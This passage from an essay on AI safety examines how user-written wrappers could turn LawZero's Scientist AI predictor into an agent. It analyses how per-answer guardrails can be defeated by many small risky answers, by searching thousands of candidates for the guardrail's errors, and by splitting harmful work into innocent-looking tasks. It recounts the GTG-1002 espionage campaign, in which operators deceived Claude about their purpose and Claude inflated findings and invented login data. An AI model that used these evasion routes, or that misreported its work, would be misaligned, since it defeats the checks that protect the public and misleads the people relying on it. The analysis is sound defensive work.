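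Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarges what an agent can do, but their net gain of four questions is weak evidence for this. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three. The starting model already followed instructions, so it was not a pure predictor.

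### Learning to act from other agents' records

Some strong results come from training without reinforcement learning. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists two agents built from base models and trained only on further text and worked examples. They solved 56% and 59% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 61% for the paper's own agent, which also had reinforcement learning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), training on worked examples brought a model to 61%, or 63% with an extra round of preparatory training. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning then changed little, but the paper describes that run as too short to measure a gain. The agents differ in their starting models and wrappers, so these figures don't show how much reinforcement learning helps. But a model can evidently reach about 60% on this benchmark without being rewarded for the results of its own actions.

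This matters for Scientist AI because learning from worked examples is a form of prediction, in which the model learns to predict the next line of a record of successful work. Consequence invariance allows this when the records are a fixed set and show what other systems did. Those systems may well have gained their skill through reinforcement learning, and the predictor could then learn it from their records. A wrapper could use that skill by querying the predictor for how a record continues, given that its last line reports success.

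One limit, which Branwen points out, is that a model trained only on expert records does badly in situations experts don't get into. This may be why the supervised model in the study by Zhai and colleagues did worse than the untrained one on the questions that needed two searches in sequence. A predictor that has read millions of records, including many failures and recoveries, should have less of this problem, but how much less is unknown.

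### How much depends on the wrapper

The simplest wrappers are now good enough for serious work. mini-SWE-agent, a widely used open-source program, has about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model one tool, a command line, and runs the usual loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with the far more elaborate OpenHands. Someone with a capable model therefore needs very little engineering to turn it into a capable agent for software work.

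Earlier models depended more on their wrappers. In the same survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 34% to 54% on the same benchmark. Many early wrappers used ReAct, a loop published in 2023 in which the model alternates between writing its reasoning and taking an action. But in a test with simulated shop customers, reported in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), ReAct was the worst of four wrappers for all three models. The test had only 15 tasks for each combination of model and wrapper, so the largest difference between wrappers was four tasks. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that early wrappers gave agents detailed instructions for planning and using tools, and that these wrappers often did not transfer to later generations of models.

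Researchers disagree about whether wrappers still matter much for strong models. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the wrapper often affects the score more than the choice of model. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46% on SWE-Bench Pro in one wrapper and 55% in another, while the six leading models differed by only 5 points in the first wrapper. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. In tests of three models in three wrappers on 642 tasks, the task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the wrapper for 0.3%. The wrapper mainly changed the cost, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in another wrapper.

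Both can be right, because the effect varies with the kind of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different wrappers agree on which models are best, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a set of tasks that involve reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on a set of tasks on live websites. *Mingbird* (2026) reports a comparison of three wrappers on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in which a single model's scores differed by up to 28 points.

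An average can also hide the fact that different wrappers solve different problems. *ReCreate* (2026) reports results for one model in five hand-designed wrappers. The best wrapper solved 147 software issues. Together, the five solved 184, but all five solved only 52 of the same issues. A user who can check the results could therefore solve 25% more issues by trying all five wrappers than by using only the best one.

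The largest recent difference came from memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, compares the same model in two wrappers. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, which raised the best score to 99.9%. At low reasoning effort the gap was wider, 17.5% against 98.0%. The better wrapper also cost less at every level of effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had already reported in July 2026 that the same two features tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

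A user of Scientist AI could not directly copy this, because the hidden reasoning comes from the model's provider and Scientist AI's predictor keeps no memory between queries. She would have to store everything as text that she or her program can read, which is closer to the Standard harness. She could save the explanations that come with the predictor's answers, if the developer releases them. Astra's 62.7% shows that a very strong model can do a lot with its own notes, but keeping useful notes would be more laborious if the developer released only probabilities.

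### Programs that predict what an action will do

Nearly all these wrappers prompt a model to continue its own work. There is much less evidence on wrappers that compare the predicted results of different actions, though an accurate predictor ought to be strongest there.

One suggestive case is Astra, which ARC Prize also tested in a wrapper where it could write and run code. For each game, the model built its own tools, including a program that represented the state of the board, search algorithms and planners. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding paths, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. In effect, it wrote both the part that answers consequence queries and the part that chooses among the answers.

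The search program also helped Astra overcome the problem of knowing which moves to try, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a Rubik's Cube. But the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A program that models a maze exactly is much easier to write than one that models a hall manager.

### What carries over to Scientist AI

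Today's most capable agents were mostly trained to act, and nobody has tested a Scientist AI at frontier scale. Scores such as Astra's therefore measure how well a trained agent performs with a good wrapper. The best evidence on pure predictors comes from work on base models, though some of those models' training data came from agents.

A wrapped Scientist AI could be weaker than those base models. Claim 4.9 may fail in practice if contextualization makes training less efficient. The guardrail may withhold answers mid-task, and a wrapper that has to reconstruct text from answers to yes-or-no questions would be expensive to run.

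A wrapped Scientist AI could also be stronger than a wrapped base model. A base model continues a record as its author might have, including any mistakes, whereas Scientist AI should be able to estimate how likely each candidate step is to work. A wrapper that ranks actions by these estimates might avoid some of the failures in the table, such as submitting work that is unlikely to pass. Scientist AI's generator and estimator together may also let it reason better than a base model does without post-training.

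Bengio and colleagues designed the predictor, so they have a stake in how capable it is when wrapped. In an appendix to the July 2026 paper, they address the objection that a useful AI system has to run experiments, gather information and adapt as it goes, so a predictor without agency would lose out to its competitors. They reply that audited code around the predictor can do these things, for instance by searching databases or running simulations. They require that tool use reduce the error on the current question and that results enter the predictor only as further information. Their safety argument would not cover training the predictor on its own interactions with the world.

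If that reply is right, a user's wrapper should benefit from much the same tools, and it need not respect the conditions. Anyone who defends Scientist AI by saying that wrapped predictors will be weak therefore has to explain why the developer's own version will not be. Part of the explanation may be that gathering information for a scientific question is easier than carrying out a long plan against resistance. The developer's scaffold may also call an untrusted agent, which can supply skills the predictor lacks.

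But a user can do this too. Kimi K2.7 Code is openly available and can already do a good deal of software work. A wrapper could let such a model handle the commands, retries and submissions, and consult Scientist AI only on hard questions, such as which of several approaches would work. The predictor's lack of practice would then matter much less. I think this is the strongest reason to expect a wrapped predictor to be competent, but a test would then have to measure how much the predictor adds to an agent the user already has.

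### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment would start with one architecture, one collection of data and one computing budget. Researchers would train an ordinary base model on the raw text and a Scientist AI predictor on the contextualized version. They would also make a copy of the base model and give it reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. All three would then run in the same set of wrappers, with the guardrail switched off so that it did not affect the results:

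- a short program like mini-SWE-agent that asks for the next step in a log;
- a program that collects several candidate steps and ranks them by their predicted chance of success;
- a small trained agent that does the routine work and consults the larger model, with a control run in which the agent works alone.

The tasks should be newer than the training data and range from a few minutes' work to several days' work for a person. Some should have no automatic check and allow no second attempt. The researchers would record how often each system succeeds on the first attempt, on at least one of eight attempts, and on all eight, as well as how many queries it uses. With 500 tasks and one run of each, the margin of error on the difference between two systems is about six percentage points. That is easily small enough to detect a gap like the 36 points between MiMo's two versions, but smaller gaps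 would need more runs.

A predictor that matched the base model in the first wrapper would support Claim 4.9. If the predictor stayed far behind the trained copy in every wrapper and added little to the small agent, its users would be limited to tasks where they can readily retry and recognise success. If it came close to the trained copy on long tasks without second attempts, most of the competence would have come from prediction, and leaving out training to act would offer little protection against a user's wrapper. Repeating the experiment without agents' records in the data would show how much of that competence the predictor had learned from other agents. LawZero could start with a 30-billion-parameter model, which is well below the frontier and the same size as the one Qin and colleagues followed through pretraining, then test whether the gap narrows in larger models.

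## Does a limit on each answer limit the whole run?

If a wrapped predictor is a competent agent, the developer's main defence is a guardrail that examines one answer at a time, but wrappers use many answers. The conference organiser's program needed about twenty to book a hall, and a program that rebuilds a language model's text from yes-or-no questions could need a million. People can assemble harmful work from answers that each look harmless. For this reason, *DreamGuard* (2026), a design for a guardrail on AI agents, judges each proposed action together with the history of the run.

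The July 2026 theorem by Bengio and colleagues also concerns harm spread across many answers, and relies on a predictor being unlikely to make many coordinated mistakes by accident. A wrapper removes this protection because it deliberately coordinates the answers toward its goal, and none of them has to be mistaken. Each answer can add a small risk that the guardrail estimates correctly and permits.

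### Two thresholds

The per-answer threshold, α, limits how far one answer may raise the log-odds of a specified harm, H. Bengio and colleagues measure the risk of the whole run separately, as

a_H(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | deploy Q behind its guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H | withhold every answer)

where Q is the trained predictor and Pₙ is the ideal honest predictor that training aims for. The whole-run threshold, A_safe, is the largest value of a_H that the designer will accept. The run here is the entire deployment, so it includes every user's queries as well as every step of a single wrapper.

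| | Per-answer threshold, α | Whole-run threshold, A_safe |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The rise in log-odds from releasing one answer | The rise in log-odds from everything the guarded predictor releases |
| Point of comparison | Withholding that answer, with the usual rule for all other queries | Withholding every answer |
| Source of the probabilities | The trained predictor | The ideal honest predictor |
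| Result of exceeding it | The developer's scaffold withholds the answer | The predictor counts as dangerous in the theorem |

Suppose the probability of H is one in a million if the system never answers, and three in a million if it answers behind its guardrail. Then a_H is ln 3, or about 1.10. An A_safe of 0.7 lets the odds roughly double, so this predictor counts as dangerous.

The developer's scaffold applies α to every query, but nothing in the running system enforces A_safe, which appears only in the safety analysis. Choosing A_safe is a value judgement. A lower value permits less harm but means more predictors count as dangerous, which Bengio and colleagues note may weaken the theorem's bound.

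To keep the log-odds finite, the paper replaces any probability below a small number ε with ε, which can hide increases in very rare harms. If ε were one in 10,000, the measured increase would be zero even if a deployment raised the risk from one in a million to fifty in a million. A designer who cares about such harms has to set ε well below their starting probability.

### The assumption that connects them

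Bengio and colleagues say that a small α does not guarantee a small a_H, because many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect. It is therefore an additional assumption that even the ideal predictor stays within A_safe, and somebody has to check or accept it for each harm and each kind of deployment. An appendix describes this assumption, along with accuracy, as the irreducible burden of the safety argument. The paper's conclusion leaves it out, listing only the premises that dangerous predictors are rare and that training does not concentrate on them.

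The estimated rise can be zero for every answer even when the whole run makes H much more likely, because each estimate considers withholding only one answer and leaves the rule for releasing the others unchanged. Suppose any one of three interchangeable answers raises the probability of H from one in a million to 100 in a million, and the other two then add nothing. If the guardrail predicts that it will release the other two, withholding one makes no difference, so the estimated rise is zero for each answer. The guardrail therefore releases all three, however strict α is, and the whole run raises the log probability of H by ln 100, or about 4.6.

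The opposite result is equally consistent with the rule. If the guardrail predicts that it will withhold the other two answers, each answer has a rise of 4.6, so it withholds all three. A guardrail that records its decisions can settle on this safer pattern, because after withholding two answers it can calculate that the third would cause that rise. But it also has to predict its own later refusals correctly.

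### A hundred small steps

Small risks can add up even without interchangeable answers. Suppose α is 0.1, the probability of H starts at one in a million, and a wrapper receives 100 answers that each add just under 0.1 to the log-odds. Together they add just under 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the probability of harm to about 2%.

| Answers released | Largest factor by which the odds can grow | Highest probability of harm |
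|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 50 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 138 | 985,000 | 50% |
| 200 | 485 million | 99.8% |

This calculation assumes that the estimates are exact, that every answer bears on the same harm, and that each rise is close to the limit. It also measures each rise with the earlier answers already released and the later ones withheld, so the log-odds after one answer are the starting point for the next and the rises add up exactly. The table therefore gives the most the rule could permit. An ordinary run would stay far below that, because most answers about conference halls don't increase the risk of any harm.

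A run with a harmful goal could come much closer. In the paper's mental-health chatbot example, the harm comes from a guardrail that misjudges every risky turn, but a perfectly accurate guardrail could also allow it. If each turn adds 0.05 to the log-odds of lasting harm to that user, an α of 0.1 permits every turn, and 100 turns add 5, which would raise a 0.1% risk to about 13%.

People and programs may also read too much into a pass. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. After a predictive guardrail gave its proposed dispute a risk score of 0.0, the agent concluded that it had met all the conditions of its procedure and went ahead with the dispute unchanged. An organiser whose program receives a hundred passes in a row could likewise conclude that somebody has checked the whole plan.

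The obvious correction is to reduce α to A_safe/N, where N is the most answers the deployment will release. If the rises from those answers add up, this keeps the total within A_safe. Bengio and colleagues mention this as one way to divide A_safe among the answers. With an A_safe of 0.7, α must be 0.007 for 100 answers and 0.0000007 for a million.

No estimator is likely to be that precise. Suppose the estimated rise for a harmless answer is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. An α of 0.1 then withholds practically no harmless answers, but an α of 0.007 withholds 24% of them. At that rate, the organiser's twenty-answer job would have about a 0.4% chance of finishing without a refusal. Since A_safe applies to the whole deployment, N must also include everyone else's answers, and the developer must know N in advance.

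### A million users

An absolute limit has a similar problem when a system has many users. Suppose a developer withholds an answer if it gives the recipient more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a specified harm. An answer with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance passes, but if a million people receive it, the expected number of harmful events is one.

The expected number of events doesn't depend on whether the events are related, but the chance of at least one does. If the users' risks are independent, that chance is about 63%. If they all depend on one shared fact, such as whether a particular piece of advice is faulty, the chance of any harm might be only one in a million, but all million users would then cause it at once. If each user receives 100 such answers and the risks add up, the expected number of events rises to 100.

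A developer might tolerate one stolen hotel deposit among a million users, but not one attack that kills thousands. A per-user limit can reflect this difference only if the developer sets it separately for each harm and accounts for the number of users.

A broad H makes the per-answer check insensitive, but the developer needs one to check the whole run. Let H be "at least one user's program causes serious harm this year", and suppose its probability is 10% if the system answers nothing. If a million answers each independently add a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the probability rises to 67% and a_H is 2.9. No single answer adds more than about 0.00001 to a_H, so the per-answer rule would pass all of them, even with an α far below 0.1.

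### Ten thousand candidates

The calculations so far assume that the guardrail's estimates are right, but a wrapper can also exploit occasional errors. Suppose a program searches for an action that serves a harmful goal, and the guardrail has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each harmful candidate. If the program tries 10,000 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (This is the same figure as for the million users because n independent chances of 1/n give roughly this result whenever n is large.) At one query per second, the search takes less than three hours.

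Reducing the probability to 1% would require a guardrail that misses only one harmful candidate in a million. These figures assume that the candidates are independent. If the 10,000 candidates are 100 ideas in 100 wordings each, and the guardrail treats every wording of an idea alike, the program has only 100 independent tries and its chance falls from 63% to 1%. If the program learns from each refusal which kinds of candidates to try next, its chance may be higher than 63%.

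Guarded agents normally try again after an action is blocked. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, the guardrail returns a short explanation when it blocks an action, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. This helps an honest user. For a delicate job, 99% of her program's proposals might be harmful. If the guardrail passes 90% of the harmless proposals and one in 10,000 of the harmful ones, only about 1% of the proposals that pass are harmful. But a user with a harmful goal has no use for the harmless proposals, so every passing proposal that serves her goal is one the guardrail should have blocked.

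The accuracy claims for Scientist AI allow for such mistakes. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough training, the predictor comes close to the ideal one on nearly all the queries it receives in use. They caution that this guarantee is distributional, so after a finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries, much as an established scientific theory can fail when an experiment tests it under new conditions.

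A guarantee about nearly all queries gives little protection against a search. Suppose the system answers a billion queries, and one user's wrapper sends 10,000 of them. The predictor could be wrong about all 10,000 and still be right about 99.999% of the total. The wrapper's queries belong to the distribution that the guarantee covers, so developers could try to anticipate them in training. But a search moves towards this particular predictor's errors, which nobody can list until the predictor exists.

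The paper's definition of a cautious predictor also allows large underestimates of rare harms. For a chosen level ρ, a low estimate counts as a failure only if it is below ρ/2 while the ideal predictor's is above ρ. With a ρ of 0.02, an estimate of 0.0001 isn't a failure when the ideal estimate is 0.019, although the harm is then 190 times as likely as the guardrail predicts. With enough training, failures become rare at any fixed ρ, but a guardrail against one-in-a-million harms would need a ρ of about one in a million, and the paper doesn't specify how much training this would take.

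The cautious bound that Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 is stronger in this respect because, with high probability, it holds for every action at once, leaving no exception for a search to find. But it requires exact calculation and a very low plausibility cut-off. It also doesn't limit the total risk of a run, since even a guardrail that uses the true risks can permit many actions whose small risks add up.

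### Remembering earlier queries

As one remedy, the developer's scaffold could include the history of past queries whenever it requests a harm estimate. It should use its own record of what it released, not the log that the user's wrapper sends.

History is most useful when two answers are dangerous only in combination. Suppose the second answer leaves the risk at one in a million for most people but raises it to one in a thousand for anyone who already has the first. If one in a thousand of those who ask for the second answer has the first, a guardrail without history estimates an average risk of about two in a million:

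| What the guardrail knows | Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier answers | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 |
| The user does not have the first answer | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0 |
| The user has the first answer | 1 in a million | 1,000 in a million | 6.9 |

A guardrail without history withholds the answer from everyone at an α of 0.5 and releases it to everyone at an α of 0.8, including the people for whom it is dangerous. A guardrail with history can refuse just those people, so in this example the extra information also benefits the 999 honest users in every thousand.

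Taking history into account makes each estimate correct for the person asking, which any limit on the total will need, but it does not limit the total by itself. The 2% result for a hundred small steps already assumed that the guardrail took every earlier answer into account.

The developer must also know which queries belong together. Unrelated questions from a thousand students sharing one university account may look like parts of a single plan, and a real plan may look like unrelated questions if one person's queries arrive under several names. Better identification reduces both errors, but it requires honest users to identify themselves and let the developer keep records of confidential work. A legitimate researcher's earlier questions may also make later ones harder to get answered. Even a complete record of queries omits whatever the wrapper obtained outside the guardrail.

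### A harm budget

The developer can limit the total risk directly by giving each run a harm budget. The scaffold subtracts each released answer's estimated rise in risk from the budget, and withholds any answer whose rise exceeds what remains. Bengio and colleagues mention such an online budget, but don't specify how it should accumulate or when it should reset.

The table compares such a budget with a fixed threshold for a run of up to 100 answers. Both allow a total rise of 0.7.

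| Answer | Estimated rise | Fixed threshold of 0.007 | Budget before the answer | Decision with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | Release | 0.70 | Release |
| 2 | 0.05 | Withhold | 0.70 | Release |
| 3 | 0.30 | Withhold | 0.65 | Release |
| 4 | 0.40 | Withhold | 0.35 | Withhold |
| 5 | 0.02 | Withhold | 0.35 | Release |

The budget is much more useful to honest users, because a job can include a few risky answers if the rest are harmless. It limits the true total risk only if the estimates are right and the separate increases sum to that total. For the interchangeable answers described earlier, it could record zero increase in risk three times while the risk grew a hundredfold. To prevent this, the scaffold has to compare each release with a future in which it withholds everything else.

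A budget in ordinary probabilities is easier to justify. Before each release, the guardrail estimates the chance that this answer will be the one that leads to harm, given everything released so far. If the estimates are right and the scaffold stops before their sum exceeds one in 10,000, the chance of harm over the run cannot exceed one in 10,000, whether or not the risks are independent. The difficulty is that the guardrail has to attribute every possible harm to some answer, including harms that develop gradually over the whole run.

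Errors also use up the budget. If the scaffold adds rises but doesn't subtract falls, random errors never cancel out. With the standard deviation of 0.01 from before, a harmless answer uses about 0.004 of the budget on average, so an honest user exhausts a budget of 0.7 after about 175 answers. If the scaffold subtracts falls too, most of the random error cancels out, but a user can make room for a dangerous answer by asking for many protective ones.

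Any reset is a compromise between limiting the total and keeping the predictor available to legitimate users. A budget of 0.7 that resets daily allows a total of 7 over ten days, enough to multiply the odds by about 1,100. But a budget that never resets would eventually cut off a hospital that had used the predictor responsibly for years.

A deployment with a million users also needs a limit on its total risk. If the developer will accept an expected 0.1 events across the whole deployment, dividing that equally gives each user a probability of one in ten million. Most users will use almost none of their share, and a few with legitimate but risky work will need far more. A shared pool would serve those few better, but a handful of heavy users could use it up for everyone.

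A harm budget barely limits the search over 10,000 candidates. A refused candidate uses none of the budget because the scaffold releases nothing, and a harmful candidate that the guardrail fails to recognise uses little because its estimated risk is low. The developer would therefore have to limit refusals too. Stopping a run at its eleventh refusal reduces the searcher's chance of success from 63% to about 0.1%. However, this limit could also stop honest users. If the guardrail refuses 5% of an honest user's harmless answers, she has about a 1% chance of being stopped in a job of 100 answers. In a job of 1,000, she should expect about 50 refusals and would almost certainly be stopped.

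### Judging the whole wrapper

Before the run begins, the developer could estimate how likely H is if the system answers this program's queries until the job is done, and how likely H is if the system answers none, instead of adding up the risks of separate answers. An accurate estimate would include accumulation across answers, the program's search through candidates, and the user's probable conduct. A limit based on this estimate, with a separate allowance for the number of users, would come closest to limiting a_H itself.

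It could also help honest people who have written a careless program. The organiser's goal, "secure a hall", sounds harmless in a query about e-mail. If the predictor receives the whole program, it can recognise that the search permits any action and gives no weight to harm. It may then predict that the program will eventually steal a password, and the organiser can correct the program before it contacts anybody.

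The estimate is much harder to make than one for a single answer because it requires forecasting everything the program may encounter, as well as the guardrail's own later decisions. The training requirements in the July 2026 paper concern questions about the effect of releasing one answer, whereas a_H compares entire policies for answering or withholding. The paper does not establish that a predictor trained on single releases would be accurate about whole runs.

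The developer would also need to know the goal, the code, the available tools and something about the user. *DreamGuard*'s guardrail receives the instruction the agent is following, but the developer of a wrapped predictor has only the user's description of her program, which may be false. If the guardrail can't tell false descriptions from true ones, it has to assign everyone the average risk. Suppose one program in 10,000 has a harmful goal and would achieve it 20% of the time. The average risk is then 2 in 100,000, so the guardrail would exclude everyone if the limit were 1 in 100,000 and admit everyone if it were 1 in 10,000.

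Inspection could separate the two groups. Among a million programs with those proportions, 100 have a harmful goal, and about 20 of them would succeed. If inspectors catch 95% of the harmful programs, five remain, and about one of those would succeed. If they also wrongly reject 2% of the honest programs, about 20,000 honest users lose access. Everyone else has to disclose code and plans that may be commercially or medically confidential.

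Approving the user's program before the run would not be enough, because she could change the line containing her goal a minute later. The scaffold would have to keep comparing her queries with the program she submitted, or the developer would have to run the program on its own machines. Running it there would let the developer see the real goal and the program's actions, but the user would no longer control her own wrapper.

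## How exposed is Scientist AI to misuse through wrappers?

In LawZero's March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse Scientist AI and write that access will have to be restricted and regulated. They are still optimistic about a public interface, which they think may need only two constraints. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode" and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. A second instance of Scientist AI would filter out questions about agents and any others whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

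A system's exposure to misuse is how much harm malicious users could do with it, given who has access and what it will answer. The constraints and the filter limit what Scientist AI will answer. Access depends on whether LawZero hosts the predictor, vets its users or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

### Fact mode and the ban on questions about agents

Contextualization lets Scientist AI separate records of what people have said from plain statements about the world. Fact mode allows only questions of the second kind, so a user can ask whether a hall has two hundred seats, but not what its manager would write in reply to an e-mail. Bengio and colleagues explain that a question of the first kind would only tell the user what a human would say. Fact mode should stop a wrapper from rebuilding human text word by word, since each query would have to ask what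 somebody would write next.

Restricting users to factual questions does not stop imitation queries, because what a person would do is also a question of fact. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what, factually, an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. The ban on questions about agents blocks this query. It also disables the conference organiser's first wrapper, which asked what a competent assistant would do next.

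Her program can switch to consequence queries. With five candidate actions in each of twenty rounds, it would send 100 queries instead of twenty. An openly available language model could easily supply the candidates.

Whether the ban affects consequence queries depends on its wording. It could cover only questions about what some agent would do, or every question whose answer depends on what agents do.

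| Question | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|
| What would a competent organiser do next? | Blocked | Blocked |
| If I e-mail three public halls, will I have a booking by Friday? | Allowed | Blocked |
| Will this policy reduce carbon emissions? | Allowed | Blocked |
| Will this drug treat this lung disease? | Allowed | Allowed |
| Will this change make the program pass its tests? | Allowed | Allowed |

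The questions about the policy and the drug come from Fornasiere and colleagues' examples of what Scientist AI is for. A broad ban would block the policy question, because emissions depend on what drivers and factory owners do. LawZero would therefore have to choose something close to the narrow ban or give up part of the system's purpose. Neither ban blocks questions about how software behaves, and a wrapper for programming or hacking relies mostly on answers to those.

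The overview also claims that Scientist AI has no drive to settle open questions by experiment, and that users have no way to give it one. This may be true of the predictor alone. But a wrapper can ask the predictor what a test would show under each of two theories, run the test, and include the result in the next query. Even the broad ban allows this if the test is physical.

When Scientist AI accepts consequence queries, the harm filter has to provide most of the protection against wrappers, including in long runs where each answer adds only a little risk.

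Even the narrow ban would exclude some people with good reasons to ask about agents. A fraud investigator, for example, may need to know what a suspect will probably do next. She would need a less restricted service, and somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

### A neutral answerer and a loyal assistant

Most people who use AI today use an assistant trained by its developer to serve them within certain limits. An assistant can refuse to help because of the user's apparent purpose. Scientist AI's predictor refuses no one and bases its answer on the evidence. The user's purpose matters only to the guardrail, which treats it as evidence about what will happen if the developer's scaffold releases the answer.

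| | Scientist AI | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user's purpose matters | In the guardrail's estimate of harm | In the model's own response and in any outer checks |
| Where refusal resides | In the developer's scaffold | In the model's weights and in any outer checks |
| What remains without the outer checks | Accurate answers to any question | The refusals the model learned in training |

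The neutral design has the advantage that people can read and change its rule for refusing. If the threshold is too loose, the developer can tighten it quickly without retraining the predictor. An assistant's learned refusals, by contrast, are spread through its weights, and the same training that makes it helpful may make it easy to persuade. Bengio and colleagues suggest that misalignment may be part of the reason a malicious user can get dangerous knowledge out of a model despite its safety training.

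The neutral design should also be harder to deceive about who is asking. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to give some protection against hostile queries, because the predictor treats untrusted text as a record that somebody said something. It would treat a user's claim to be a security tester the same way. Suppose that one in a thousand people who ask for help probing a computer network is a criminal, and that all the criminals but only half of the honest people claim to be testers. About two in a thousand of those who make the claim are then criminals, so an honest guardrail would slightly raise its estimate of the risk in response to the claim, whereas an assistant might lower its estimate. But the guardrail still could not identify the one criminal among roughly 500 self-described testers.

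The best argument for the assistant is that its refusals are part of the model. Someone who gets past the outer checks, or steals the weights, still has to deceive the model or retrain it. An assistant can also ask what the work is for and suggest a safer way to do it. Refusals also hinder honest users. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post, cites how quickly Anthropic's Claude Fable "seizes up" as a sign of how much the company worries about bioterrorism.

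Trained refusals might also restrain the developer's own staff, at least until somebody retrained the model. With Scientist AI, whoever controls the scaffold can get accurate answers for any purpose. They could also exclude the concentration of resources in a single actor from the harms the guardrail checks for.

LawZero could not easily prevent misuse by training the predictor to refuse requests, because its answers would then depend on something other than the evidence. It would no longer be honest in the sense that the safety argument requires. LawZero could instead place a separate assistant between the user and the predictor, but anyone with the weights could run the predictor without the assistant.

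Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge the unease about perfect neutrality, writing that human interests rightly shape human science and that responsibility depends on this partiality. They propose a disinterested machine because nobody is yet sure that AI can handle such responsibility. Their proposal is a reasonable answer to the risk of hidden goals, but whoever controls access to the machine is still responsible for preventing misuse.

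### A wrapper built for espionage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which spies built a wrapper around a trained assistant. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

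The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to several instances of Claude, tracked the attack's progress, and combined the results across sessions. Its tools were overwhelmingly open-source security software.

Anthropic says it trains Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. The operators got past this training by lying about who they were and what the work was for, and by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

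Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as the move from reconnaissance to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing it.

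Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that did not work. Some of its important discoveries turned out to be public information. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An honest predictor could reduce this obstacle. If it gave a set of login details only a 4% chance of working, the operators would know not to rely on them.

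The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. At its peak, the framework sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations. It could do this because it hosted the model and could observe how people used it. By then, however, the group had broken into some of its targets.

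A guarded Scientist AI would have had some of the same trouble, because a filter that checks each answer separately would have received the same innocent-looking tasks. The ban on questions about agents would have made little difference, since most of the tasks were about computers, not agents. An honest guardrail might have given less weight to the false identities.

Anthropic names no victims and gives no technical traces that would let other organisations recognise the attack. It does not explain how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure. In its two timed examples, the operators account for about 3% to 5% of the total working time, if one pairs the shortest times in the ranges with each other and the longest times with each other. The share therefore depends heavily on whether one counts hours, tasks or decisions. Anthropic calls the campaign the first documented cyberattack largely executed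 without human intervention at scale, although people approved the critical steps. It also has a commercial interest in advising security teams to use AI for defence.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis from Anthropic, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The GTG-1002 campaign used thirty catalogued attack techniques, compared with a median of sixteen, but several low-risk actors used more than thirty. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to the way its framework chained the techniques together. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with risk (r = 0.27). A filter that looks for dangerous techniques one request at a time could therefore easily miss the most dangerous wrappers.

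Such wrappers are no longer rare. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of the same scaffolding.

### Hosted, vetted and open access

If LawZero hosts the predictor, every query passes through its scaffold. LawZero can then keep logs, limit the number of queries, check users' identities and close accounts. These measures could expose a pattern like GTG-1002's even if each answer passed the filter.

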